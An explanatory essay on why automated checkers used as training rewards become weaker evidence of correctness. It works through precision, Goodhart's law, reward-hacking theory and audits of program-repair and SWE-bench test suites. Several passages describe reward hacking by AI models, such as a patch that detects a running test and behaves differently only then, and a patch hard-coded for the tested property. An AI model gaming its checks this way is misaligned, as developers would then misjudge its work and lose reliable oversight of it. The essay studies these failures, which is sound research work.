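# Why automated checkers used as training signals lose value as evidence of correctness

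## Checkers, training signals and what a passing result shows

An automated checker accepts, rejects or scores a piece of work without a person looking at it. Programmers have used such checkers for decades, for example by rerunning a program's tests before releasing a new version. Developers of AI models use them to judge whether a model's finished work is right. They also use them during training, where the checker's output, called the reward or training signal, determines how the model changes. Because training selects for whatever satisfies the checker, a pass may afterwards be weaker evidence that the work does what someone wanted.

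The generator is the AI model that produces the work. Intent is what the person who set the task wanted, including the parts they never wrote down.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second largest distinct number in a list, and there are three tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [10, 40, 20, 30] should give 30, and [-1, -5, -3] should give -3. A program that sorts the list from high to low and returns the second item passes all three. But given [5, 5, 3], it returns 5 instead of 3, because it doesn't remove duplicates. The tests don't reveal this error because none of their lists contains a duplicate.

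### Test suites, static analysers and model graders

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. AI coding ability is largely measured this way. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model real bug reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the existing ones, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. In mathematics, an answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference solution, an answer already known to be correct. This comparison can go wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal as numbers but different as strings of characters.

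A linter, or more broadly a static analyser, applies fixed rules to the code without running it and reports issues such as unused variables, mismatched types or calls with known security problems. These tools produce many warnings, and *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some are false alarms. A linter would probably report nothing on the sorting program above, because the code is tidy and valid even though it computes the wrong result.

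A model grader is a language model, or a reward model trained for the purpose, that scores the work. It may use a reference solution, a rubric (a written list of criteria), or neither. Model graders can score essays and open-ended answers, for which no test could be written. Anthropic lists their drawbacks as cost, inconsistent verdicts on the same work, and the need to calibrate them against human graders. A model grader that read the sorting program might detect that it doesn't handle duplicates, but it might also pass the program because of a confident comment at the top of the file.

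*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the trade-offs between kinds of checker. Unit tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to exploit, but cover "only a thin layer of intent". Model graders are also cheap and cover more, but a generator that keeps improving can learn to exploit them. Expert human review covers intent well and is hard to exploit, but it costs far too much to use on every answer in a training run.

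Developers often combine checkers. Anthropic gives an example evaluation in which a model must fix a login system that accepts empty passwords. Two tests confirm that the system rejects empty and null passwords, three static analysers check the code, a model grader applies a code-quality rubric, and another check searches the security log for a record of the blocked attempt. Anthropic says the example is a showcase and that most coding evaluations in practice use unit tests plus a rubric.

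All three kinds also serve as rewards. For its reasoning tasks, DeepSeek trained with rule-based answer checks in mathematics and predefined test cases in programming, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It did not use learned graders at that stage because it had found them prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task setter did not intend. Static analysis is a less common reward, but Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four code-writing models with a static checker as one of five alternative rewards. Static analysis is appealing partly because it is faster than running the programs.

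### How a checker trains a model

The training method discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a short cycle. The developer samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the model to make the correct answers more likely, and repeats the process with the same questions. An answer counts as "correct" if the checker gives it a high score. With unit tests, the reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

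A common version of the adjustment, called group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the others to the same question. Its central quantity is the advantage:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the generator writes eight programs for the second-largest task and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The training algorithm then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make the word choices in the passing programs more likely and those in the failing programs less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. This is why, as Lambert reports, many developers restrict training to problems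 that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

Ordinary fine-tuning goes over its examples once or twice, whereas this kind of training can make hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems, using the same checkers each time. The formula also has no term for intent, so if one of the two passing programs handles duplicates properly and the other is the sorting program, both get +1.73. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the mathematics of the method that it amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

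People who train models with automated checkers know that the checkers are imperfect, but they have assumed that a test suite or an answer key is at least difficult to game. Lambert gives this difficulty as the reason most developers don't use learned graders for mathematics and code. Whether the assumption holds seems to depend a good deal on the checker.

### Choosing without training

Best-of-N selection uses a checker's scores without changing the generator. The developer samples N answers to a question, scores them all and submits the one with the top score. For example, the developer might sample ten programs, run the three tests on each and submit one that passes. The next ten programs the model generates are as likely to be bad as the first ten.

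Best-of-N is a useful comparison because it only selects among answers the model would have written anyway, so anything that goes wrong comes from the selection. Training also selects among answers, but it changes what the model writes next as well. Rejection sampling is a hybrid in which the developer picks the top-scoring answers, as in best-of-N, and then fine-tunes the model on them.

### Why intent is wider than the checker

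Adding [5, 5, 3] to the test suite fixes the problem with the sorting program, but the task still doesn't specify what the function should return for [7] or [5, 5], where no second distinct number exists. It could raise an error, return nothing, or return the only number there is. The person who set the task may have no opinion until they see a program do something they dislike. *The Verification Horizon* argues more generally that intent is underspecified by nature, and that its owner often cannot state it in full until a counterexample exposes the gap.

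A stricter suite can also make the opposite mistake and reject valid programs. If its author adds a test that requires an error for [7], the suite will reject a program that returns nothing, though returning nothing is an equally sensible reading of the instructions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found both kinds of fault. Some tests enforce implementation details the instructions never mention, and so reject working solutions. Others cover too little of the requested feature, and so accept incomplete ones. The auditors trace part of the problem to the tests' origin. Open-source developers wrote them to validate one particular change, often after a long discussion, and never meant them as a standard for every possible solution.

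Sometimes a checker's result conflicts with its designers' intent in a way they could hardly have foreseen. In one test Anthropic describes, its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's rules. The model found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution did, and the checker marked it as a failure.

Tests also leave some qualities of a program unmeasured. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, point out that a program may meet its functional requirements and still expose a security flaw, or behave correctly but be slow or hard to understand. Developers can add a separate reward for each quality, but they must then decide how to weigh, for example, security against readability, and training will follow whatever weights they choose.

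The best measurement of this gap comes from project maintainers, who judge patches by more than whether they pass the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches, without telling them which patches came from an AI. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automated tests. That figure already allows for inconsistency among the reviewers, who accepted only 68% of the human-written patches they were shown, even though the projects had merged them. Some of the rejected AI patches failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written by the project's standards.

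The result needs careful interpretation because the models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt each, and received no reviewer comments to act on, as a human contributor would. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the complaints about style, but such prompting would help because the tests did not check style.

### Counting what a pass is worth

"Correct" has to mean correct by some stated standard of what was intended. A checker errs when its result departs from that standard, either by accepting wrong work (a false positive) or by rejecting correct work (a false negative).

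Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers to the second-largest task, and a careful reader who knows what the task setter wanted finds that 400 are correct. The checker passes 98% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. (The rates are made up for easy arithmetic; measured ones vary enormously from checker to checker.)

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passes | 392 | 60 | 452 |
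| Checker fails | 8 | 540 | 548 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The precision of a pass is the share of accepted work that is correct, which here is 392 out of 452, or 86.7%. Someone with a passing program wants to know this number. The remaining 13.3% of passes are wrong. This share is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that pass (10% here), but the two can differ greatly.

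The likelihood ratio of a pass is how many times more likely correct work is to pass than wrong work. Here it is 98% divided by 10%, or 9.8. It measures how much a pass should change someone's confidence that an answer is correct. Before the tests ran, the odds that an answer was correct were 400 to 600, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 9.8 gives odds of about 6.5 to 1, which is the same 86.7% probability as before. If the likelihood ratio were 1, correct and wrong work would pass equally often, and the test results would give no information about correctness.

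Precision depends heavily on how often the generator's answers are correct. If the same checker is used on a harder problem, where only 1 answer in 100 is correct, and both of its pass rates stay the same, the likelihood ratio is still 9.8. But precision falls to about 9%, because wrong answers now far outnumber correct ones and 10% of them still pass. Similarly, a generator that gets better at a task can raise precision even if the checker gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

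Precision also sets the limit for best-of-N. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the case where the developer submits a random answer from among those that pass, and submits nothing if none do:

chance of submitting a correct answer = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the chance that a single answer passes, which is 45.2% in the table. One sample gives a correct submission 39.2% of the time, two give 60.7%, five give 82.4% and ten give 86.5%. Even a million samples would raise this only to 86.7%, because the extra samples supply more false positives along with more correct answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that, with unit tests, no amount of resampling reduces the chance that a passing answer is a false positive.

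The likelihood ratio depends on the generator as well as the checker. The three tests are fixed, so a given program either always passes or always fails, apart from accidents such as a timeout, which might account for the 8 correct programs that failed. The 10% is therefore the share of this generator's wrong programs that pass, not a risk that applies equally to each one. For example, 60 of the 600 wrong programs might be the sorting program, which always passes, while the other 540 contain blunders that the tests always catch. In that case, the 10% reflects how often this generator writes the sorting program as much as the quality of the tests. A generator that wrote it more often would give the same three tests a higher false-positive rate.

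The table describes answers from a model trained without these tests. If the developer now uses the tests as the reward, training will change how many of the next 1,000 answers are correct and which kinds of mistakes appear in the rest. The 86.7% and the 9.8 may therefore no longer hold.

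## The argument that selecting for a pass weakens the pass

The case for expecting both numbers to fall starts from three premises:

1. The checker accepts some wrong work.
2. The generator can produce some of the wrong work that the checker accepts.
3. Training makes whatever passes more frequent, whether it is right or wrong.

Together, the three premises imply that wrong work that passes becomes more common with training. But so does correct work that passes, and the probability that a passing program is correct depends on how the two compare. So even if the premises are all true, the argument needs a further step to show that a pass has become weaker evidence.

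### Whether the premises hold

Hardly anyone disputes that checkers accept some wrong work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives a general reason: a checker compresses everything that matters about a piece of work into one score, so very different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a flawed grader might give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated argument. There are exceptions, though. If a function has only 200 possible inputs and someone knows the right output for each, 200 tests will catch every program that gives a wrong output, so the argument doesn't apply.

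The premise about the generator is easier to attack. This kind of training only strengthens answers that the model samples. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, point out that it therefore can't create an answer whose starting probability is zero. If a model never writes a particular kind of bad program, training can't reinforce that kind of program.

A training run that samples eight answers to each of 1,000 tasks and goes over the tasks 100 times draws 800,000 answers. A trick for passing the checker that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given answer has a 55% chance of appearing at least once in that run. The chance can also rise during training, because a model that gets better at reading files and running commands may find ways to pass that were practically out of reach at the start.

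Training can increase wrong passes in two ways. In selection, it makes passing outputs more frequent, including wrong ones the model already produced. In learned exploitation, it gives the model new ways to pass without doing the task. Selection alone is enough for the argument. The sorting program that mishandles duplicates is an ordinary beginner's mistake, and a model could easily write it before any training on the three tests.

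The argument's premise is that training strengthens right and wrong passes alike, since the formula for the advantage gives both the same +1.73. This might be false for some mistakes, because what a model learns on one task affects its work on others. Checking for duplicates helps with many programming tasks, whereas ignoring them is harmless only where the tests contain none. Training on a thousand tasks might therefore strengthen the correct approach more than the faulty one. The premise probably still holds for shortcuts that work on many tasks, such as copying expected outputs from the examples in the instructions.

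### When training also makes more work correct

The most natural objection is that training makes more of the work correct, which is why developers do it. Extending the previous section's table of 1,000 answers takes this into account. Suppose training on the three tests raises the number of correct answers from 400 to 700, and the checker then passes 99% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The last column shows a more successful run, with the same pass rates but 900 correct answers. All the numbers are invented.

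| | Before training | After, 700 correct | After, 900 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, passes | 392 | 693 | 891 |
| Wrong, passes | 60 | 180 | 60 |
| Correct, fails | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Wrong, fails | 540 | 120 | 40 |
| Precision of a pass | 86.7% | 79.4% | 93.7% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 9.8 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

In the run with 700 correct answers, the generator makes half as many mistakes as before, but more of them pass the tests. Wrong answers that fail dropped from 540 to 120, while wrong answers that pass tripled from 60 to 180. Someone who uses every passing program now gets a wrong one 20.6% of the time, up from 13.3%.

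In the run with 900 correct answers, precision is higher than it was before training, so the same person is better off, but little of the improvement comes from the tests. Someone who picked an answer without running the tests would already have a 90% chance of getting a correct one, and a pass raises this only to 93.7%. Before training, a pass raised the chance from 40% to 86.7%.

So a pass can lose value in two ways. Precision can fall, which matters to anyone who uses work because it passed. Or the likelihood ratio can fall, which means that running the checker adds less to what people already knew about the generator. The second loss is easy to miss because people often learn how good a generator is from the same checker. In the 700-correct run, 87.3% of answers pass, so a developer who looks only at the test results will overestimate accuracy by 17.3 percentage points, up from 5.2 before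 training.

In this example, failures keep nearly all their value as evidence that an answer is wrong. Wrong answers were 45 times as likely to fail as correct ones before training and 40 times as likely afterwards, so a developer can still reject failing programs with some confidence.

These tables assume that the checker's false-positive rate jumps from 10% to 60%. Rad and colleagues analyse what happens if the rate stays fixed. They use Youden's index, or J, which is the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. For the three tests before training, J is 98% − 10%, or 0.88. They find that the share of wrong answers falls towards zero when J is positive, rises until wrong answers dominate when J is negative, and has no systematic trend when J is exactly zero. As long as J is positive, a noisier checker slows learning but doesn't change the final outcome.

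They tested this by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Its accuracy on separate validation problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as the analysis predicted.

If real test suites worked this way, the likelihood ratio would stay at 9.8 and precision would rise towards 100%. I think whether they do depends on whether the checker's errors are random. If a wrong program passes by luck, it will probably fail the next time the model writes it, so over many samples it earns less reward than a correct program. But the sorting program passes every time, so training doesn't discourage it. As the other mistakes disappear, it makes up a growing share of the wrong answers, and the false-positive rate rises. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates may drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the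 direction of learning at each moment.

### What selection does on a single task

It's possible to work out what selection does by itself, with no new tricks. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the trained model close to the starting model. The training then maximises:

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets how much it counts. The best possible trained model has a simple form:

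new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works through the case where the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The formula gives the best model because, for any candidate model, the quantity to maximise equals β × (log Z − D), where D is the candidate's divergence from the distribution in the formula. Z is the same for every candidate and D can't be negative, so the best candidate is that distribution itself, for which D = 0.

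With a pass/fail reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, e^(1/β) ÷ Z, so correct and wrong programs that pass keep the same relative frequency. On the second-largest task, 392 passes were correct for every 60 that were wrong, so precision stays at 86.7% however weak the penalty becomes.

The likelihood ratio doesn't. The next table applies the formula to the original 1,000 answers, with weaker and weaker penalties.

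| Answers that pass | Answers that are correct | Wrong answers that pass | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.2% (before training) | 40.0% | 10.0% | 86.7% | 9.8 |
| 90% | 78.2% | 54.8% | 86.7% | 1.82 |
| 99% | 85.9% | 93.0% | 86.7% | 1.07 |
| 100% (the limit) | 86.7% | 100% | 86.7% | 1 |

This follows because the odds that a passing answer is correct equal the odds that any answer is correct multiplied by the likelihood ratio of a pass. Selection keeps the odds for a passing answer at about 6.5 while raising the odds for any answer from 0.67 to 6.5, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1. At that point every answer passes, and running the tests gives no information.

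The generator's accuracy still more than doubles. But the share of wrong answers stops falling at 13.3%, whereas in the analysis with fixed error rates it falls to zero. The limit is the same as for best-of-N, and for the same reason. Dymetman shows that as the penalty vanishes, the best model approaches the starting model with its failing answers removed.

The derivation gives the divergence needed to reach a 100% pass rate, which is the negative natural logarithm of the starting pass rate. This is 0.79 for the second-largest task and about 3.9 for a task that the model passes only 2.1% of the time. The derivation doesn't give the number of training steps needed to reach that divergence, which depends on the training method and its settings.

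Real training may also miss the ideal solution. A neural network can't represent every possible set of probabilities, and Dymetman argues that under a weak penalty it will tend to concentrate on a few passing answers, because those are easy to represent. He demonstrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, where nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. With a fairly weak penalty, the trained model put 97% of its probability on one passing sequence, although the ideal solution spreads it over all nine.

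If this happened on the second-largest task, the model might write the same program almost every time. Precision would then be close to either 100% or 0%, depending on which program it was, and the reward is no higher for the correct one. Without the penalty, which some researchers recommend dropping altogether, a model that always writes the sorting program gets the same perfect score as one that always writes a correct program. Ideal selection therefore gives a constant 86.7%, but a real run could end above or below that.

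### What selection does across easy and hard tasks

When developers train on many tasks at once, even ideal selection can lower precision. Suppose there are equal numbers of two types of task, A and B, and every correct answer passes. On type A tasks, the starting model gives a correct answer with probability 0.5 and a wrong answer that passes with probability 0.01. On type B tasks, which are much harder, these probabilities are 0.001 and 0.02.

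With 1,000 attempts at each task, task A produces 510 passes, 500 of them correct, and task B produces 21, one of them correct. Together, 501 of the 531 passes are correct, so precision is 94.4%. Nearly all of task B's passes are wrong, but there are too few of them to lower the precision much.

Selecting for a pass changes the mix of answers a model produces. The first column of this table shows how strongly training favours a passing answer over a failing one, which is e^(1/β) in the formula.

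| Factor favouring a pass | Task A pass rate | Task B pass rate | Precision over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 51.0% | 2.1% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 17.7% | 82.9% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 51.4% |

Precision on each task is the same in every row: 98% on A and just under 5% on B. The overall figure drops because passes on task A can't quite double, while passes on task B can grow almost 48-fold. By the end, half of all passes come from a task on which the model is nearly always wrong. The model has learned no new way to pass, and its overall accuracy has doubled, from 25% to 51%. But the likelihood ratio, which started at about 50, has fallen to 1, so here a pass loses value in both senses.

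This example uses numbers chosen to make the effect large. The drop in precision depends on the tasks with the lowest pass rates also having the lowest precision. That seems plausible for hard tasks, since correct answers are rare and even a few false positives can outnumber them. If most of task B's passes were correct, precision would hardly change.

The common practice of training only on problems of medium difficulty also gives some protection, because it would exclude task B. Even without it, learning on task B would start slowly, because there is an 84% chance that none of the eight samples in a group pass, and the model learns nothing from such a group. But of the answers to task B that do pass, 20 out of 21 are wrong.

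### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure used as a proxy for it. The paper distinguishes four forms, which often occur together.

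In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raised the score. If quality and error both follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. An answer that scores 6 is still better on average, but by less than the two-point difference in scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. It describes this form of Goodhart as seemingly the easiest to deal with, because one can discount the score. Treating a passing program as 86.7% likely to be correct is such a discount.

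In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that may read too low in wind stronger than they were built for. Something similar could happen with tests. A programmer may know from experience that programs that get three lists right usually get other lists right too. But that experience comes from programs written to solve the task, and it does not apply to a program that only stores the three expected answers.

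Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be longer and better, so a model grader may learn to reward length. Selecting for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. The usual example, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Training is similar because the reward shapes the behaviour that later undermines it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that its measured curves may not hold for models capable of adversarial strategies, which the models it tested were too weak to use.

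Pure selection on one task is closest to the regressional form. It can happen without anyone trying to cheat, and a fixed discount on a pass stays accurate throughout. Learned exploitation is more like the extremal and adversarial forms, where the right discount changes as training continues, so a developer who measured the checker's precision before training would be using an outdated number.

Goodhart's law doesn't imply that optimising a proxy always does harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. When they are fairly common, the highest scores go mostly to answers with very large errors, and optimising can do harm.

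None of this work predicts how soon a checker loses value. Manheim and Garrabrant say that Goodhart effects matter more with more optimisation, but give no rate, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang study what happens in the limit. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) comes closer, though its result is about distance from the starting model rather than training time. It shows that, for graders trained on people's preferences, true quality can rise at most with the square root of that distance, up to a ceiling set by the amount of preference data.

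### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A developer might hope to find a checker that is imperfect but safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when this is possible. In the paper's terms, a proxy reward, such as a checker's score, is hackable if one policy, or way of behaving, scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving the proxy score can never reduce the true reward.

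"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. Imperfect proxies can therefore be safe, at least for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't.

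This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the owner's true measure. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time scores lower on the proxy, at 0.9, even though its true score is higher, at 1.9.

The main theorem generalises this. Suppose the available policies include an open set, which roughly means that every small change in behaviour is possible from some policy. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing. If two rewards use different weights, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. The theorem still applies when we consider only policies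 that come close to the maximum proxy reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain an open set.

For a pass/fail checker that judges single answers, this means that only a checker with no errors is unhackable. In the second-largest task, for example, one model writes a correct program half the time and a program that crashes the other half. Another writes the sorting program 60% of the time and a crashing one 40%. Moving from the first model to the second raises the pass rate from 50% to 60% but lowers the share of correct answers from 50% to zero.

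Skalse and colleagues prove that when there are only finitely many policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected a condition of this theorem, which requires the policies to differ from one another in more than one direction.

Real language models fit neither case neatly. Their parameters can change in tiny steps, so they aren't limited to a short list of policies. But they have far fewer parameters than there are possible programs, so they can't make every small change in behaviour. Strictly, the main theorem doesn't cover them, but the example with the sorting program still applies because it needs only two models that a developer could plausibly end up with.

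The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One pair of badly ranked policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other. The definition also counts cases where excellent behaviour gets a low score, which are often harmless because training is unlikely to find that behaviour. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem makes no assumption about the path training takes, so it can't show how likely hacking is or how long it would take.

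### Signals that people game

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which people know how they will be judged and change their behaviour to look better. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes people who differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how good they are at gaming the judgment. As the stakes rise or gaming becomes easier, their behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about the quality the observer wants to know.

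In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), the same economists give this a simple form:

observed score = natural score + m × β × gaming ability

Here β is how strongly decisions depend on the score, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. This β is unrelated to the penalty above. When a search engine scores web pages, for example, some site owners are better than others at tuning their pages to rank highly.

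In one of their examples, natural scores and gaming ability vary equally, are unrelated to each other, and m is 1. If decisions ignore the score, it explains all of the variation in natural quality. If a naive decision-maker sets β to 1, the score explains only half of that variation. A decision-maker who keeps re-estimating the relationship and adjusting the rule settles at a β of about 0.68, where the score explains 68% of the variation.

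The best choice is lower still, at about 0.59, where the score explains 74%. The data would then seem to justify relying more on the score, but that would increase gaming. Frankel and Kartik therefore recommend committing in advance to underuse the data. The closest equivalent for an AI developer might be to stop training on a checker while its results still look informative.

The loss of information depends on people differing in their ability to game the test. If everyone inflated their score by the same 10 points, the observer could subtract 10 and lose no information. This correction doesn't work for pass/fail tests, because once every program passes, the results no longer distinguish one program from another.

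The model also differs from AI training because its agents understand the rule and respond to it on purpose, whereas selection alone can move a generator towards passing answers. The model compares outcomes after people have adjusted and leaves out how long the adjustment takes. Frankel and Kartik describe their main point as qualitative.

Higher stakes don't always make a score less informative. *Stakes and Signals*, an economics working paper, compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between high- and low-income students was larger on the entrance exam, which is consistent with richer students preparing more for it. Yet the entrance exam scores were more informative about how students later did at college.

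This may be because preparing for the exam, or being able to, is related to doing well at college. Frankel and Kartik's result can reverse if the observer cares enough about gaming ability as well as natural quality. Training on tests could have a similar benefit if a generator learns to pass them by accounting for unusual inputs, because that also helps on inputs the tests leave out, but not if it stores the expected answers.

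## Audits of test suites: how much wrong work passes

The false-positive rates discussed so far have been hypothetical. Researchers began measuring real ones about a decade ago in automatic program repair, where a program searches for a change to faulty code that makes its tests pass. Most of these systems did no learning and simply tried edits until one passed, much like best-of-N with a very large N, so their results show the effect of selection without learning.

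### Program repair by search

GenProg, a prominent early program repair system, randomly edits a faulty program by deleting code or copying lines from elsewhere in it. It favours versions that pass more tests, recombines them and stops when one passes every test. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the published patches of GenProg and two similar systems and examined each one that passed. For every passing patch they judged wrong, they had a test that exposed the error.

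| System | Patches analysed | Patches that really pass the tests | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Even among patches that really passed, precision was between 4.5% (GenProg) and 11.1% (AE).

The drop from 414 to 110 came from faults in the checking. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only whether it exited without reporting an error. For the PHP language, the harness ran its test script on the patched copy of PHP, so a patch that crashed PHP could count as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches that GenProg found by random search produced the right outputs.

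Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 GenProg patches that passed were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to adding an early exit. Often one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature was enough to pass. In libtiff, a check for integer overflow sometimes fired when it shouldn't have. One test covered that case, but none covered a case where the check should fire, so patches that deleted the check passed. Deleting it reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

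Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The better tests eliminated the false positives, but GenProg's search still didn't reach any correct patches.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used much smaller programs so that each could have two independent test suites. They collected 998 faulty programs from students in an introductory C course, had GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) repair them against the instructor's tests, and then ran the second suite. The median patch from each system passed every test used in the repair but only 75% of those in the second suite. That figure is a share of tests, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the patches were wrong.

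Smith and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the median of three numbers. The student's version passed six of the instructor's seven tests. GenProg repaired it against the other suite, in which many inputs contain repeated numbers. The repaired program passed that whole suite but only five of the instructor's tests, so it did worse on the instructor's tests than the original. The students' own fixes also failed some tests in the second suite, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the tools.

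Neither study separates the quality of the tests from the quality of the search. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, came closer by counting the patches that two newer systems, SPR and Prophet, could generate. For most of the programs they studied, wrong patches that passed the tests were hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. For PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program in the study, such wrong patches were only tens of times as common.

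Expanding the search to include more kinds of edits meant that it contained correct patches for more defects. But the systems often found correct patches for fewer defects, partly because testing took longer and partly because a wrong patch passed first. The order of the search also mattered. The basic search included a correct patch for 19 defects. SPR, which orders patches by hand-written rules, reached a correct patch before any wrong one passed for 11 of them. Prophet, which learned its ordering from patches written by people, did so for 15. The tests were the same, so the value of a pass as evidence of correctness depended on which patches the system tried first.

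### The same tests against a stronger attacker

Modern coding models are much better generators than GenProg, and their developers train and evaluate them on test suites from the same kind of source, open-source projects. For *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and had a language model attack the tests. The audit has four steps:

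1. The attacker writes patches intended to pass the tests without properly fixing the bug.
2. The project's own test software runs each patch in an isolated copy of the project.
3. For each patch that passes, the auditor compares the code with the reference solution to catch exact copies, then runs both on new inputs and compares their behaviour.
4. A task counts as hackable if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the reference.

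With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. One passing patch checked whether a particular test was running and changed its behaviour only then. Another was supposed to make a documentation feature work for every property of a class but handled only "bar", the property the test used.

The audit compares patches with the reference fix because an attacker can write a correct patch by accident. An earlier version skipped this comparison and reported 14 hackable tasks. In three of them, the only patches that passed were identical or equivalent to the reference fix, so the patches that passed were correct.

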